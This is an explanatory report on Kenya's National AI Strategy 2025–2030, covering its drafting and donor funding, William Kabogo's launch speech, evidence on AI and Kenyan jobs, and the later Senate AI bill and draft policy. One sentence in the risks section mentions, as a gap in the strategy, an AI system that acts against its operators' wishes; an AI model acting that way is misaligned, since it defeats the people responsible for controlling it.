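# William Kabogo and the launch of Kenya's National AI Strategy 2025–2030

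## What is Kenya's National AI Strategy, and who prepared it?

The *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025), by Kenya's Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy, is the country's first national plan for artificial intelligence (AI). It sets goals in seven areas, from data centres to school lessons, and lists projects for the years up to 2030. The strategy does not have the force of law, so its projects are what the government intends to do and place no duties on companies. William Kabogo, the minister responsible, launched it in Nairobi on 27 March 2025. CIPIT's *The Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030* counts Kenya as the 16th African country to adopt a national AI strategy. CIPIT is a law and technology research centre at Strathmore University, and its staff helped draft the government's strategy.

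### Kabogo's office and the dates of the drafting

Kabogo is a Cabinet Secretary, the Kenyan equivalent of a minister. He was previously governor of Kiambu county and member of parliament for Juja (Office of the President of Kenya, *Kabogo, Kinyanjui, and Kagwe Take Oath of Office*). His ministry handles communications policy and the spread of internet access and online government services. One of his first pledges was to get 1,450 local digital hubs running (Kerubo, 2025, *Kabogo pledges to launch 1,450 digital hubs, safeguard AI*). President William Ruto gave him the post in a reshuffle that the technology site Techweez (2024) reported on 19 December 2024. Members of parliament approved him on 16 January 2025, and he took the oath the next day (Kimani, 2025, *CSs Kagwe, Kabogo and Kinyanjui sworn in at State House*). On 18 January he took over from Musalia Mudavadi, who had been acting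 head of the ministry since December (Olale, 2025, *Kabogo officially assumes ICT docket, urges responsible use of social media*).

Most of the drafting was over before Kabogo was sworn in on 17 January 2025. CIPIT dates the start of the work to April 2024, when Eliud Owalo ran the ministry. Margaret Nyambura Ndung'u succeeded Owalo later that year and left in the December reshuffle. The ministry opened a public consultation on a complete draft on 14 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Kenya*, an entry in a database of technology regulation. That draft, *Kenya National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy 2025–2030* (2025), already has the final version's seven themes, main projects and account of the drafting method.

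The acknowledgements in the published strategy also seem to date from Ndung'u's time in charge. John Tanui, the Principal Secretary (the senior official who runs the ministry's department for ICT and the digital economy), signed them. He thanks "our Cabinet Secretary" and says "her support" was essential. Ndung'u is a woman, while Owalo, Mudavadi and Kabogo are men. Tanui's office probably wrote the passage under Ndung'u, and nobody corrected it. This can't be checked against the January draft, which has no acknowledgements. But the final edit does look hurried, because the table of Kenya's limitations still contains a bracketed note for the drafters to expand a definition.

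The ministry revised the text in the ten weeks between draft and launch, and Kabogo headed the ministry for nearly all of that time. It changed the vision of Kenya from "an African leader" to "a regional leader". It added passages on cyberattacks, disinformation and unauthorised surveillance, and a project to promote the inclusion of women and people with disabilities in AI. It also dropped some measures of progress, including the number of start-ups with at least $10 million in funding. The strategy has no list of changes, so it is unclear which came from public comments and which from Kabogo. His only visible contribution is the signed foreword.

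### The drafting process

The drafters began with a literature review that included other countries' AI strategies, and they mapped the groups with a stake in Kenya's. They then interviewed officials and development partners, consulted AI specialists, and held focus groups with people from industry, universities and civil society. They also collected opinions through an online survey and town halls for technology communities in the counties. Nine organisations convened the town halls, including innovation hubs, a university, the Kenya Private Sector Alliance and United Disabled Persons of Kenya.

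Responses to the strategy's survey came from 17 of Kenya's 47 counties, mostly from people in academia, civil society and business. The ministry does not give the number of respondents, interviews, focus groups or town halls. It is therefore hard to say how well the findings represent Kenyans at large. The choice of technology hubs as venues suggests that the drafters heard mainly from people who already knew something about AI.

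Alongside the research, a large group from the AI field held three in-person workshops to agree on a roadmap, a vision and guiding principles. It then elected a smaller working group of specialists, which held four workshops in person and two online. The working group checked the research findings, gave written comments and helped a "strategy formulation team" choose priorities.

The January draft explains how the picking worked, in a passage that the ministry cut from the final version. The drafters sorted their findings into strengths, limitations, opportunities and challenges, and crossed these in pairs. They asked, for instance, how Kenya could use a given strength to seize a given opportunity. This produced 593 options:

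| Pairing | Options |
|---|---|
| Strengths and opportunities | 202 |
| Strengths and challenges | 156 |
| Limitations and opportunities | 98 |
| Limitations and challenges | 137 |

They graded each option from A, "vital to survival as Kenya", down to D, of unknown or no importance. Only the A options went forward, and the drafters grouped them into the seven themes. Most ideas were dropped at this stage, which is also the least documented. The draft does not name the people who did the grading or give the number of options graded A.

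Two validation workshops followed, one for public bodies and one for the AI community. According to the strategy, participants were "largely in agreement". The January draft contains the same sentence, so both workshops took place before the general public saw the text. The public then had six days to comment. The ministry's *Call for Comments on the Draft Kenya National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* (2025) set a deadline of 19 January and asked people to fill in a template with the exact wording of each amendment they wanted. Kenya's constitution requires public participation in policymaking, and six days is a short time to read a 70-page draft and propose amendments.

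### Who paid, who advised and who wrote

The European Union and Germany's Federal Ministry for Economic Cooperation and Development (BMZ) funded the strategy through GIZ, the German government's development agency. GIZ runs a Kenyan-European programme called the Digital Transformation Center. FAIR Forward, a GIZ initiative on AI within that programme, gave technical advice throughout the drafting, according to the funder's own account, BMZ Digital.Global's *Poised to be an AI powerhouse*.

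The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, an international network, ran the project. Tanui credits it with leading the town halls, focus groups and interviews, and an annex names it as the implementer. The Global Partnership describes its own role more modestly, as supporting the consultations. Tanui also thanks Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) for their "support", without specifying whether this was money, staff or advice. The funding statement on the last page names only the EU and BMZ.

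The annex also lists the people involved:

- The steering committee had eight members. Seven, including the chair, came from the ministry, and the eighth represented FAIR Forward.
- The working group had 24 members. Four worked for GIZ and three for the ministry. The rest came from the telecoms company Safaricom, Microsoft, a broadcaster, the bankers' association, AI start-ups, law firms, research institutes, the standards bureau, the defence ministry and the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, among others.
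- The seven technical experts included the project's lead consultant, from the University of Nairobi, and three people from the Global Partnership.

*Kenya Unveils AI Strategy 2025-2030 to Lead Africa's Digital Future* (Ranjan, 2025), published shortly before the launch, credits the working group and the steering committee with developing the strategy. The technical experts probably did much of the writing, since the strategy describes the working group as helping a separate formulation team, and the experts' job titles cover law, governance and technology. GIZ had more people in the working group than the ministry did. The list does not show which members were elected at the workshops and which held a seat because of their employer.

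### Vision, pillars and enablers

The strategy's vision is for Kenya to lead its region in AI research, in innovation and in bringing AI products to market, with social and economic benefits for the whole population. It has seven themes: three "pillars", which Kenya needs to build its own AI, and four "enablers", which support all the pillars. Each theme has a goal, objectives, "flagship projects" and indicators of progress.

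| Theme | Role | Example of a project |
|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | Pillar | Three AI-capable data centres within five years |
| Data | Pillar | Local data labs with clean datasets for researchers and developers |
| Research and innovation | Pillar | Computing credits and development tools for 500 AI start-ups |
| Talent | Enabler | Basic AI lessons in schools |
| Governance | Enabler | A national policy on AI and emerging technologies |
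| Investment | Enabler | A national innovation fund that gives grants for AI development |
| Ethics, equity and inclusion | Enabler | Mandatory ethical impact assessments for AI in the public sector |

The ministry's launch notice, *Kenya's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy 2025-2030 launched*, words the pillars differently from the strategy itself. It calls the second pillar "Data and AI Governance" and adds commercialisation to the third. The strategy treats governance as an enabler, with its own goal and projects.

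The most ambitious project is a national AI chip factory, also within five years. It is meant to reduce Kenya's reliance on foreign technology suppliers, and one of its indicators is the number of semiconductors Kenya exports. The strategy's analysis of the country gives reasons to doubt that this is feasible. It lists inconsistent electricity and water supply among the obstacles to AI in Kenya, and chip fabrication needs a steady supply of both. It also notes that a few companies in rich countries control the world's advanced hardware. The data centres are a more modest aim, because Kenya already has several private ones that operators could upgrade.

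Other plans are for using AI in particular sectors, including healthcare, education, agriculture, security, public services and small business. The government has chosen some early applications, most of them built on language models: a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and childbirth in local languages, tutoring systems for schools, and audio farming advice.

### Local ownership and donor influence

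Self-sufficiency is one of the strategy's guiding principles. It calls for Kenya to become a net exporter of AI technologies and to put local talent and products first. But the ministry warns that Kenya's AI sector depends heavily on money and help from international bodies and private firms, which could make local projects less autonomous and harder to sustain. Foreign donors paid for the strategy itself, so the warning applies to it too. Interviewees also told the drafters that donors coordinate their support poorly and that big technology companies have too much influence.

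There is still a fair case that the strategy is Kenyan. A government taskforce reported on AI and blockchain in 2019, and the National Digital Master Plan for 2022–2032 called for an AI strategy before work on this one began. Most of the named contributors work for Kenyan institutions. Several projects would not benefit foreign suppliers: public purchasing rules that favour Kenyan AI products, stronger requirements to keep data in the country, and the chip factory.

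The strategy's list of projects includes three requests made during the consultations. Focus groups asked for data processing inside Kenya and for AI lessons earlier in school, and interviewees asked for "sandboxes", controlled settings in which developers can test AI under a regulator's supervision. Town hall participants asked the government to consider a welfare system for workers who lose their jobs to automation. No project provides for one, although the strategy includes a general commitment to address job losses.

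The strategy's stakeholder map is harder to reconcile with the language of participation. It rates eight groups by their interest in the strategy and their influence, defined as the ability to "sanction or reward" it. Development partners, including GIZ, the EU, the IDRC and the FCDO, appear among the investors, with high interest and influence, and "must be involved". Citizens appear among the customers, with high interest but low influence, and are to be "involved periodically". The map may well describe accurately who held power over the project, but it also gave donors a firmer place in the process than it gave the public.

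A statement on the strategy's last page makes the contents "the sole responsibility" of the ministry and adds that they do not necessarily reflect the views of the EU or BMZ. Funders commonly attach such statements to work they pay for, and this one does not establish who shaped the text. The praise for the process comes from people connected to it. BMZ Digital.Global quotes Germany's deputy ambassador, whose government was a funder, and CIPIT's director Melissa Omino, who was the project's legal expert.

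Donors were clearly involved in preparing the strategy, providing money and advice and taking part in discussions. The documents don't link any particular project to a donor's demand. Donors' influence may well be greater after the drafting than during it. The strategy says that an AI industry needs a "significant outlay of capital", and it lists far more projects than a government short of money could start at once. If outside funders pay for some of these projects, they will have a large say in which parts of the plan Kenya carries out.

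## What happened at the launch, and how did Kabogo make the case for AI?

More than 500 people from government, industry and academia attended the launch at Nairobi's Kenyatta International Convention Centre on 27 March 2025, according to BMZ Digital.Global. Kabogo, the chief guest, argued that Kenya would adopt AI in any case, that AI could help the economy grow, and that workers would need new skills. The published accounts of his speech contain no figures for expected growth or jobs.

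### The other speakers

Tanui described what the government already had in place, including its innovation hubs and a new centre for training in digital skills and AI, which it had opened with the United Nations Development Programme (the ministry's launch notice). He said the government had also approved a national cloud policy, which he expected to give more people access to AI and other digital tools.

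John Kiarie, the member of parliament for Dagoretti South, wanted to spread AI more widely through the 1,450 digital hubs that Kabogo had already pledged.

The EU ambassador, Henriette Geiger, praised Kenya's attention to inclusion and ethics. She promised that the EU would invest in secure digital infrastructure, help set up research partnerships and support Kenya's work on AI governance. Germany's deputy ambassador, Alexander Fierley, praised the consultations and said AI was "too powerful to be left to a chosen few" (Kimani, 2025, *Kenya launches National AI strategy with Ksh.152B implementation budget*). He thought cooperation on AI regulation could benefit both countries. The French ambassador, Arnaud Suquet, spoke about France's work with the University of Nairobi and its wish to invest in people as well as technology.

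### What Kabogo said

The ministry does not seem to have published a full text or recording of the speech, and the quotations in its notice and in the press differ in wording. Kenya News Agency's *CS Kabogo Unveils AI Strategy 2025-2030 to Lead Kenya's Digital Revolution* quotes Kabogo as calling AI "an imperative", while TV47's *Kenya unveils AI Strategy 2025-2030 to drive digital transformation* quotes him as calling it "a necessity". The two reports are otherwise so similar that both may come from one press release. His line about Kenyans as "architects" of their digital future appears in at least four versions, all with much the same meaning.

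Some later coverage is also unreliable on the date. TechTrendsKE's *Kenya AI Strategy 2025-2030 Unveiled* puts the launch in 2027, and in March 2026, a year after the launch, The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub* described it as recent.

The order of Kabogo's points is unclear, but they fit together as a five-step argument. The table compares them with the foreword he signed and with the strategy's section on AI's importance to Kenya.

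| Kabogo's speech | His foreword | The strategy's section on importance |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya will adopt AI; the open question is how to shape it | The government is committed to "embracing" AI | The government can stimulate adoption by private firms |
| AI can drive economic growth | Growth is one of AI's benefits, with no figure | AI could raise GDP significantly, with no figure |
| Kenya should create AI as well as consume it | Kenya should be an African hub for AI research and products | Local AI would attract investment and suit Kenya better than imports |
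| AI will automate some work and create other work | No mention of jobs | AI can create jobs; no mention of losses |
| The priority is to give workers the right skills | Kenya needs to build up its AI talent | New courses and training should close the skills gap |

### Adoption, growth and home-grown AI

Kabogo was largely right that Kenyans would adopt AI, at least for personal use. Capital FM's *AI revolution or hype?* cites research in 54 markets which found that 97.5% of Kenyan internet users aged 16 and over had used an AI tool in the previous month, the highest rate in any of those markets. But by the strategy's figures, only about 41% of Kenyans were online in early 2024, so the result leaves out a large part of the population. Trying a chatbot is also a much smaller step than reorganising a business or a public service around AI. The ministry seems to accept that firms need encouragement,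 since it suggests in the strategy that government demand for AI could lead the private sector to adopt it too.

The strategy's case for growth is plausible but vague. It gives examples of how AI could raise output, such as more productive farms, cheaper healthcare and better transport, but doesn't estimate how much any of them would add. Its only figures are for the world and Africa. It cites a projection by the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers that AI could add up to $15.7 trillion to the world economy by 2030, and it puts the gain for Africa at $1.2 trillion, or 5.6% of the continent's GDP. The African figures can't both be right. If $1.2 trillion were 5.6% of GDP, Africa's economy would be worth about $21 trillion, but it is worth roughly $3 trillion. The figures may come from an estimate for a larger region.

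A narrower outside estimate, from the consultancy Access Partnership, put the possible gain from AI by 2030 at up to $136 billion for Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa together. Citizen Digital's *Artificial Intelligence readiness*, which quotes this figure, adds that the benefits depend on investment in workers and infrastructure and on policies that encourage innovation. The International Labour Organization (ILO) and the World Bank warn in a joint paper that AI may disrupt work in developing economies before it makes them more productive, partly because these countries have weaker digital infrastructure.

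Kabogo's call for Kenya to create AI is better supported. The country had over 393,000 programmers on the coding platform GitHub in 2024, the fifth-highest number in Africa, according to Zawya's *Kenyans, Ugandans gaining little from AI jobs despite high training*. The same article describes two obstacles. Funding for Kenyan start-ups fell by a third that year, to $318 million, and many of the AI jobs Kenyans already do are poor jobs. The UN's trade and development body found that highly educated people in Kenya and India often labelled text and images or moderated content. Some data workers in developing countries spent up to ten hours a day on such tasks for less than $2 an hour.

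People interviewed for the strategy made the same complaint, that Kenyans are stuck in entry-level AI jobs. Kenyans therefore already help produce AI as well as use it, but that has not been enough to bring good jobs. Good jobs depend largely on whether Kenyans own the products and do the skilled parts of the work.

### The jobs claim

Kabogo told the audience that AI would automate some work but would "also create new job spaces". Owili and Aoko wrote in *Kenya unveils Ksh 152B AI development plan*, a report for the national broadcaster, that he "allayed fears of job losses". In the strategy, the ministry lists labour disruption first among citizens' concerns and names manufacturing, agriculture and services as sectors where many people expect job losses.

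In August 2026 Philip Thigo, the government's special envoy on technology, forecast that 170 million new jobs would appear by 2030 and 92 million would disappear, a net gain of 78 million (Capital FM's *AI will take some jobs — but create 78 million more* (2026)). These are the World Economic Forum's global figures, and they cover other changes in the economy as well as AI. Kenya could lose jobs even if the world gains that many. Thigo was also blunter than Kabogo had been at the launch, saying, "The reality is jobs will be lost."

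Of the three sectors in the strategy, services look the most exposed to AI. The ILO estimated that 34% of jobs in high-income countries were in occupations exposed to generative AI, against 11% in low-income countries (UN News, 2025). A World Bank report gives higher figures, including 40% for emerging and developing economies (People Daily's *Will AI make Kenya's youth rich or redundant?*). The numbers depend on the definition of exposure, but both institutions find less exposure in poorer countries. The World Bank attributes this partly to those countries' larger share of farming, manufacturing and informal work.

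In The Fuller Project's *Women workers at high risk from automation*, labour activists say that 30,000 women have already lost work on Kenya's tea plantations, but the cause was harvesting machinery, not AI. Lemma (2025) says in *The AI Time Bomb* that AI puts 2.5 million jobs at risk across Kenya, which is not a forecast that all of those jobs will be lost.

#### Outsourced and freelance work

Outsourcing is the service industry where the risk matters most for government policy. Kenya began training graduates for online freelance platforms in 2016, and the government hopes to create one million outsourcing jobs in five years (Business Today). The Cabinet has also adopted an outsourcing policy (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya's Cabinet forms AI committee, adopts outsourcing policy*).

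Eight days after the launch, Semafor's *AI threatens Africa's outsourcing market, report warns* (2025) covered new research that cast doubt on such plans. The research firms Caribou and Genesis Analytics, working with the Mastercard Foundation, had examined outsourced work in Africa task by task. They concluded that AI could automate about 40% of the tasks by 2030 and only 10% were fully resistant to automation. Half of the tasks in customer service, which made up 44% of the sector's employment, were at risk. Caribou's *AI in the BPO and ITES Sector in Africa* adds that junior roles and those held mainly by women are more exposed than others.

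An employer that automates half of someone's tasks may give that person other work instead of cutting the job. But AI has improved a lot since the researchers made their estimate. On one index, the share of online freelance work that the leading AI models can complete rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16% in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Kenya bet its graduates on gig work in 2022*.

The same article, which summarizes *New York Times* reporting, describes losses that have already happened. Researchers estimate that at least 40,000 people in Nairobi wrote essays for students overseas at the peak early this decade. That trade has shrunk to almost nothing. It helped students cheat, and the Kenyan government never condoned it, but it could pay well. Teresios Bundi, who had a degree in public health, ran an essay business that earned him at least five times what a job in his field would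 have paid.

Transcription declined earlier, from 2017, as speech recognition improved. Tanui told the newspaper that he still believed in Kenya's potential as an outsourcing hub.

*AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work* (Latif, 2026) gives a less bleak account of freelancing. Latif modelled AI's effects on the individual tasks in writing, virtual assistance, transcription and software development. All four scored high for disruption, meaning how much the work changes, but lower for vulnerability, meaning the threat to people's livelihoods. Vulnerability was lower partly because freelancers do many unpaid tasks, and AI can save them time on these.

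Latif then compared the model with a survey of 52 freelancers in Nairobi and 20 follow-up interviews. They reported doing their tasks differently and facing growing competition, though those who adapted their skills or used AI strategically had different concerns about losing work. The sample is small, and the survey probably misses many people who have already quit freelancing.

#### New jobs

Some evidence supports Kabogo's prediction of new work. Vacancies requiring AI skills grew fourfold in Kenya between 2021 and 2024, according to World Bank research described in *Kenya among countries with high job vacancies requiring AI skills* (Mwita, 2026). This shows that employers want these skills, but a fourfold rise from a low starting point can still mean few jobs.

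Official figures for formal employment in information and communication also rose, from 132,100 in 2021 to 150,500 in the 2026 Economic Survey. In *Will Kenyan workers survive AI jobs onslaught?*, Kajilwa (2026) calls this steady growth, but the yearly figures he gives show a sharp slowdown, from 8,400 jobs added in 2022 to 600 in the latest year. The figures exclude informal work and don't show whether AI affected job growth.

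Kabogo's claim is therefore true in the weak sense that AI is both removing and creating work in Kenya. The losses in essay writing and transcription are easier to see than the gains. None of these studies compares the losses and gains for the whole country, so the evidence doesn't fully support his reassurance.

### Skills as the answer

Kabogo said AI was "not here to replace us but to enhance our potential", so Kenya should focus on giving its workforce the right skills. He also proposed bringing university students who had studied AI into the public service. Owili and Aoko report a firmer plan, with a law under which ministries would hire technology graduates as "AI officers". Neither version gives a number of posts or a budget for them.

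The proposal would address a weakness in government. Interviewees told the strategy's drafters that officials might lack the skills to use AI fully or to maintain the systems the government buys. The proposal would also create some jobs directly, but more than 100,000 people graduate from Kenyan universities each year, and ministries could hire only a small fraction of them. The drafters also heard that university courses often don't match what employers need, so suitable candidates may be hard to find.

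Others have since made the same case for training. In February 2026, Wanjiru Kariuki, who leads skills development at the labour department, called displacement "one of the greatest risks" but argued that with preparation Kenya could turn it into a chance for reskilling (Kajilwa (2026), in *State pushes for just transition for businesses in AI age*). Mitesh Shah, who runs the technology distributor Mitsumi, says companies can train the staff whose work they automate and move them to other roles.

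Boniface Asiligwa, who heads the Kenyan branch of a professional body for information systems auditors, doubts that companies would want to find new roles for workers replaced by AI. He says companies adopt AI to cut costs, and a firm that automates the work of 1,000 clerks saves little if it has to redeploy them all.

Training also leads to jobs only if employers want to hire the people who complete it. The Kenyans who label data for $2 an hour often already have degrees. Winnie Karanu, who directs Microsoft's AI skills programme, warned that young people with AI training would not find jobs if employers saw no use for the technology. Thigo said in August 2026 that skilled people must also build things that "create economic value" (allAfrica's *'Jobs Will Be Lost'* (2026)).

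Training is likely to help most where AI changes a job without removing the demand for it. One Nairobi essay writer now drafts with AI, rewrites the text by hand and says that business is as good as ever. Frida Mwangi, an experienced transcriber, was told by her employers to correct AI transcripts. This took her longer than typing them herself because the software got medical terms wrong, and then the work stopped. A course in AI would not have brought her customers back. Kabogo's reported remarks at the launch don't mention the welfare system that town hall participants had requested for people in her position.

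## How do Kabogo and the strategy propose to handle AI's risks?

Kabogo has described AI's risks mostly in general terms, and his main proposal was a law that he promised to send to Parliament within four months of the launch. The strategy lists more risks and puts an AI law late in its plan. By December 2026 the ministry had published a draft national AI policy, but Kenya still had no dedicated AI law.

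### What Kabogo has said about risk

According to Kimani, Kabogo told the launch audience that Kenya must balance AI's potential against the risks of malicious use. He also wanted "ethical principles" to guide the pursuit of growth through AI. In his reported remarks, he didn't specify the kinds of misuse or the principles. The only specific harm he mentioned was the automation of jobs, and he immediately predicted that new jobs would emerge.

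Kabogo spoke about risk again in July 2026, when the ministry published its draft AI policy. *State tightens rules on AI use of Kenyans’ data* (Ogada, 2026) reports Kabogo's view that the policy would let innovation thrive while protecting citizens from emerging risks. In a statement that Capital FM published, he spoke of protecting fundamental rights and said he wanted Kenya's AI to be secure and in line with national values.

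None of these remarks mentions deepfakes, disinformation, elections or the possibility that people could lose control of highly capable AI systems. Kabogo may have discussed them elsewhere, or in parts of his speeches that the press did not quote. Disinformation is the most pressing of these subjects for Kenya, which holds its next general election in August 2027.

Thigo, the technology envoy, has been more specific. Speaking on Capital FM in August 2026, he named loss of human agency, children's safety and exclusion as concerns. By loss of agency he meant people relying on AI so heavily that they stop thinking for themselves, not AI systems escaping human control. "We are basically outsourcing our lives and our brains to these machines," he said, calling this "the number one risk".

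Kabogo's and Thigo's worries call for different remedies. The government can outlaw malicious use and punish offenders, but a law can do little about over-reliance, which comes from ordinary people using legal products as their makers intended. Thigo's answer was "fluency", by which he meant that families should understand the technology instead of leaving digital decisions to their children. He also urged Kenyans to consider how they use AI, not only how many of them use it.

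His third concern, exclusion, was that AI would advance too fast for most people to keep up. He proposed shared computing facilities to cut costs for users such as small farmers, who could not pay for their own.

### The risks in the strategy

Kenya's Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy discusses AI's risks more broadly in the strategy than Kabogo did in his speech. In the introduction, it names automated cyberattacks, disinformation campaigns and unauthorised surveillance as forms of misuse, and in a later section it lists eight concerns among citizens. The table lists the main risks alongside projects that could reduce them.

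| Risk | What people fear | A relevant project |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Automation in manufacturing, agriculture and services | A review of employment law |
| Unequal access | Only a small part of the population benefits | Wider broadband coverage |
| Loss of control over data | Misuse of personal data, and "data colonialism" by big technology companies | Stronger requirements to keep data in Kenya |
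| Bias and surveillance | Discrimination and invasive monitoring | Rules on data labelling that address bias |
| Cyberattacks | Automated attacks | A task force on AI threats within a planned national cybersecurity centre |
| Disinformation | Deepfakes that weaken trust in institutions and elections | Partnerships with global technology companies |

The remaining concerns include weak regulation, the loss of skilled people to other countries and the energy that data centres use.

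Surveillance is an awkward risk for the ministry to handle, because the government itself could be doing it. The strategy names security as a priority sector for AI. The mandatory ethical assessments of public-sector AI would offer some protection, and so would a planned complaints channel, for which the strategy suggests the national ombudsman. But one of the indicators for this work is a fall in reported incidents of unsafe or harmful AI. A good complaints channel would probably increase reports at first, so the ministry could appear to be failing even if it did this work well.

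Neither the strategy's introduction nor its list of concerns covers risks from highly capable AI systems, such as a system that acts against its operators' wishes or helps someone build a weapon. Its survey of world politics cites the 2023 Bletchley Declaration as an example of international cooperation. In that declaration, Kenya and other governments warned that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, so the drafters knew of the debate.

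### The governance plan

The strategy's governance projects run roughly in this order:

1. The ministry writes a national policy on AI and other emerging technologies, along with a cybersecurity policy.
2. It develops Kenyan standards for ethics and safety, and applies them through safety audits and technical specifications.
3. It sets up a national AI risk and safety institute.
4. It introduces "soft" regulation, which usually means guidance and voluntary codes, and opens sandboxes in which regulators can learn what rules AI needs. It also reviews existing laws on employment, intellectual property and computer crime.
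5. "As AI matures in Kenya", it develops an AI act with detailed regulations.

The list of projects doesn't set a strict timetable. It has no dates, and it numbers the sandboxes after the act, although they are meant to inform later rules. The act is the only one of these projects that depends on a condition, the maturity of AI, which the list doesn't define. The accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) also reads the strategy as a plan to move gradually towards regulation as more of the economy adopts AI.

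This order is sensible because lawmakers who wait can see which harms actually occur in Kenya, and they are less likely to write rules that new technology soon makes obsolete. The weak point is enforcement in the meantime. The plan doesn't explain what power an auditor would have over a company that refused an audit, and it gives the safety institute no budget, staff or legal powers.

### Kabogo's promise and the Senate's bill

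Kabogo's promise at the launch doesn't fit this plan well. He said he would send Parliament an AI bill within four months (by late July 2025) that would provide a framework for funding and regulation. At that point the national policy, the safety standards and the institute did not exist. He may have meant a modest bill that mainly set up and funded institutions. If he meant a full law to regulate AI, he was promising to start with what the strategy puts last.

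The ministry does not appear to have sent Parliament a bill by that deadline or since. In November 2025 it began drafting the national policy instead, as Chepkorir (2026) reported in *Kenya Begins Drafting National AI and Emerging Technologies Policy*. In July 2026, Ngugi (2026) wrote in *Kenya's AI Policy, As the Government Sees It* that the government's approach included "a dedicated Bill" and tighter cybercrime law, but by then a bill from outside the ministry was before the Senate.

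Karen Nyamu, a nominated senator, sponsored that bill, the Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026. It had its first reading on 2 April 2026, according to Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026), a legal guide. The bill classifies AI systems as unacceptable, high, limited or minimal risk. It would ban unacceptable-risk systems, which pose severe threats to health, safety, fundamental rights or society.

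It would also create an AI commissioner who could register and audit AI systems, investigate complaints and enforce the rules. The commissioner would need at least a master's degree and ten years' experience in AI governance and institutional leadership. TechCabal's *Kenya’s AI bill creates a new digital sheriff with sweeping powers* (2026) points out that few people can have that much experience in so new a field.

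The bill's penalties caused the most trouble. Companies would face fines of up to 5 million Kenyan shillings (roughly $40,000) or a percentage of their annual turnover, and makers of harmful deepfakes could be jailed for up to two years. The Senate's committee on information and communication technology rejected the bill in October 2026 (Ngugi, 2026, *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*). Its members thought the fines, criminal charges and compliance duties together would drive local developers out of a young market. Ngugi calls the bill Kenya's first attempt at a dedicated AI law, which is further evidence that Kabogo's bill never reached Parliament.

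On 4 December, Whitehead (2026) reported in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* that the committee had recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill. This may be the October decision again, but the reason is now that AI legislation should wait for a national policy. The committee's position is therefore closer to the strategy than Kabogo's promise was. The full Senate makes the final decision.

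### The case for light regulation, and its critics

The committee has some reason to fear for local developers. As Ngugi points out, Kenya's AI sector is largely made up of start-ups that adapt free, open-source tools for farming, health, lending and education. They have thin margins and no legal departments. A rule that takes a large foreign company's lawyer a few days to deal with could use up a start-up's whole budget for the year.

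Vellum's *Examining Kenya’s Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges* adds that other bodies can already do much of the proposed commissioner's work. Kenya's central bank, for example, supervises how banks introduce new technology, and a second regulator might only duplicate its checks. Some companies have also begun to regulate themselves, including the Nation Media Group, which has adopted its own AI policy. Afriwise's *Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* supports the bill's aims of ethical use, transparency and human rights, but warns of overreach, legal uncertainty and harm to innovation.

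These are good arguments against Nyamu's version of the bill but weaker ones against having an AI law at all, because senators could cut the penalties and exempt small firms while keeping the ban on the most dangerous systems. Existing oversight also leaves gaps. The central bank can supervise a bank's lending software, but it has no authority over an employer that screens job applicants with AI, and a newspaper's internal policy gives no rights to people outside the newspaper. The Data Protection Act of 2019 offers some protection against automated decisions, but Ngugi still sees a gap without a dedicated law.

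Muchiri thinks a lack of suitable regulation also keeps Kenya from adopting AI as fully as it could. She makes this point in *A Review of Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030: The Hits and Misses*, which the University of Cape Town's law faculty published in 2025.

She lists as "hits" the strategy's bold vision, its aim of a robust governance framework, its guiding principles, its choice of priority sectors and its public participation. Her praise for the participation seems generous, given the six-day comment period and the choice of technology hubs for the town halls.

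In the "misses", which are more original, Muchiri argues that the strategy treats local communities as sources of data, testers and passive consumers, when they also create and look after knowledge that AI depends on. For instance, health software is of little use to many patients unless it works in their language, and speakers of that language have to help adapt it.

She also faults the strategy for relying on intellectual property law and ignoring the customary laws by which communities govern shared knowledge. She writes that exclusive rights in a compilation of African languages have already held back further linguistic research. The planned pregnancy chatbot could run into the same problem, because it needs text or speech from people who use local languages, and the organisation that compiles this material might own the collection.

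### The draft policy of July 2026

The ministry had planned to finish the national policy by June 2026, according to Chepkorir. Instead, it opened a public consultation on a draft on 21 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. The ministry's *Call for Comments on the Draft Kenya Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies Policy* (2026) set a deadline of 4 August. Two weeks was an improvement on the six days allowed for comments on the strategy, but the ministry again asked people to supply the exact wording of each amendment.

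In a statement published by Capital FM, Kabogo appealed to researchers, companies, students and "every citizen" to take part. Laban Ayiro, the vice chancellor of Daystar University, had asked for a more selective process because he expected "obvious answers" from people who knew little about AI. The ministry's template probably favoured the people Ayiro wanted to hear from, since lawyers and companies are more used to drafting amendments than most citizens.

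A working group of people from government, universities, start-ups and civil society led the drafting. Ngugi (2026), in *Kenya AI Policy Draft Released for Public Consultation*, lists the EU, Germany, Canada and the British High Commission among the supporters. Much the same foreign backers supported the strategy.

#### Protections for users and workers

The draft policy has stricter requirements for AI systems that could do more harm. High-risk systems would need impact assessments and independent audits, according to Techpoint Africa's *Kenya's draft AI policy is open for public feedback*. People would have the right to know when they are dealing with AI, and a human would have to oversee high-risk decisions about someone's health, legal rights or public benefits. Companies would have to explain individual decisions and give people a way to challenge them, as well as publish how their systems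 work.

The draft includes pay benchmarks, mental health support and protection from harmful material for Kenyans who label data and moderate content. The strategy's drafters had heard complaints about poor AI jobs, and these measures deal with working conditions. The draft includes protections for traditional knowledge and language resources, which partly address Muchiri's criticism. But she also argued that communities should help govern this knowledge, and protection alone would not give them that role.

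#### Foreign companies and data

Inside Privacy's legal commentary, *Kenya’s AI Strategy 2025–2030*, described the strategy as domestic in focus. The draft policy has a much wider reach. It would cover foreign providers whose systems have "direct and foreseeable effects" in Kenya, according to Issaias and Khaoma in *Kenya’s AI governance framework continues to take shape*. A company could fall under the rules without ever offering its product to Kenyans.

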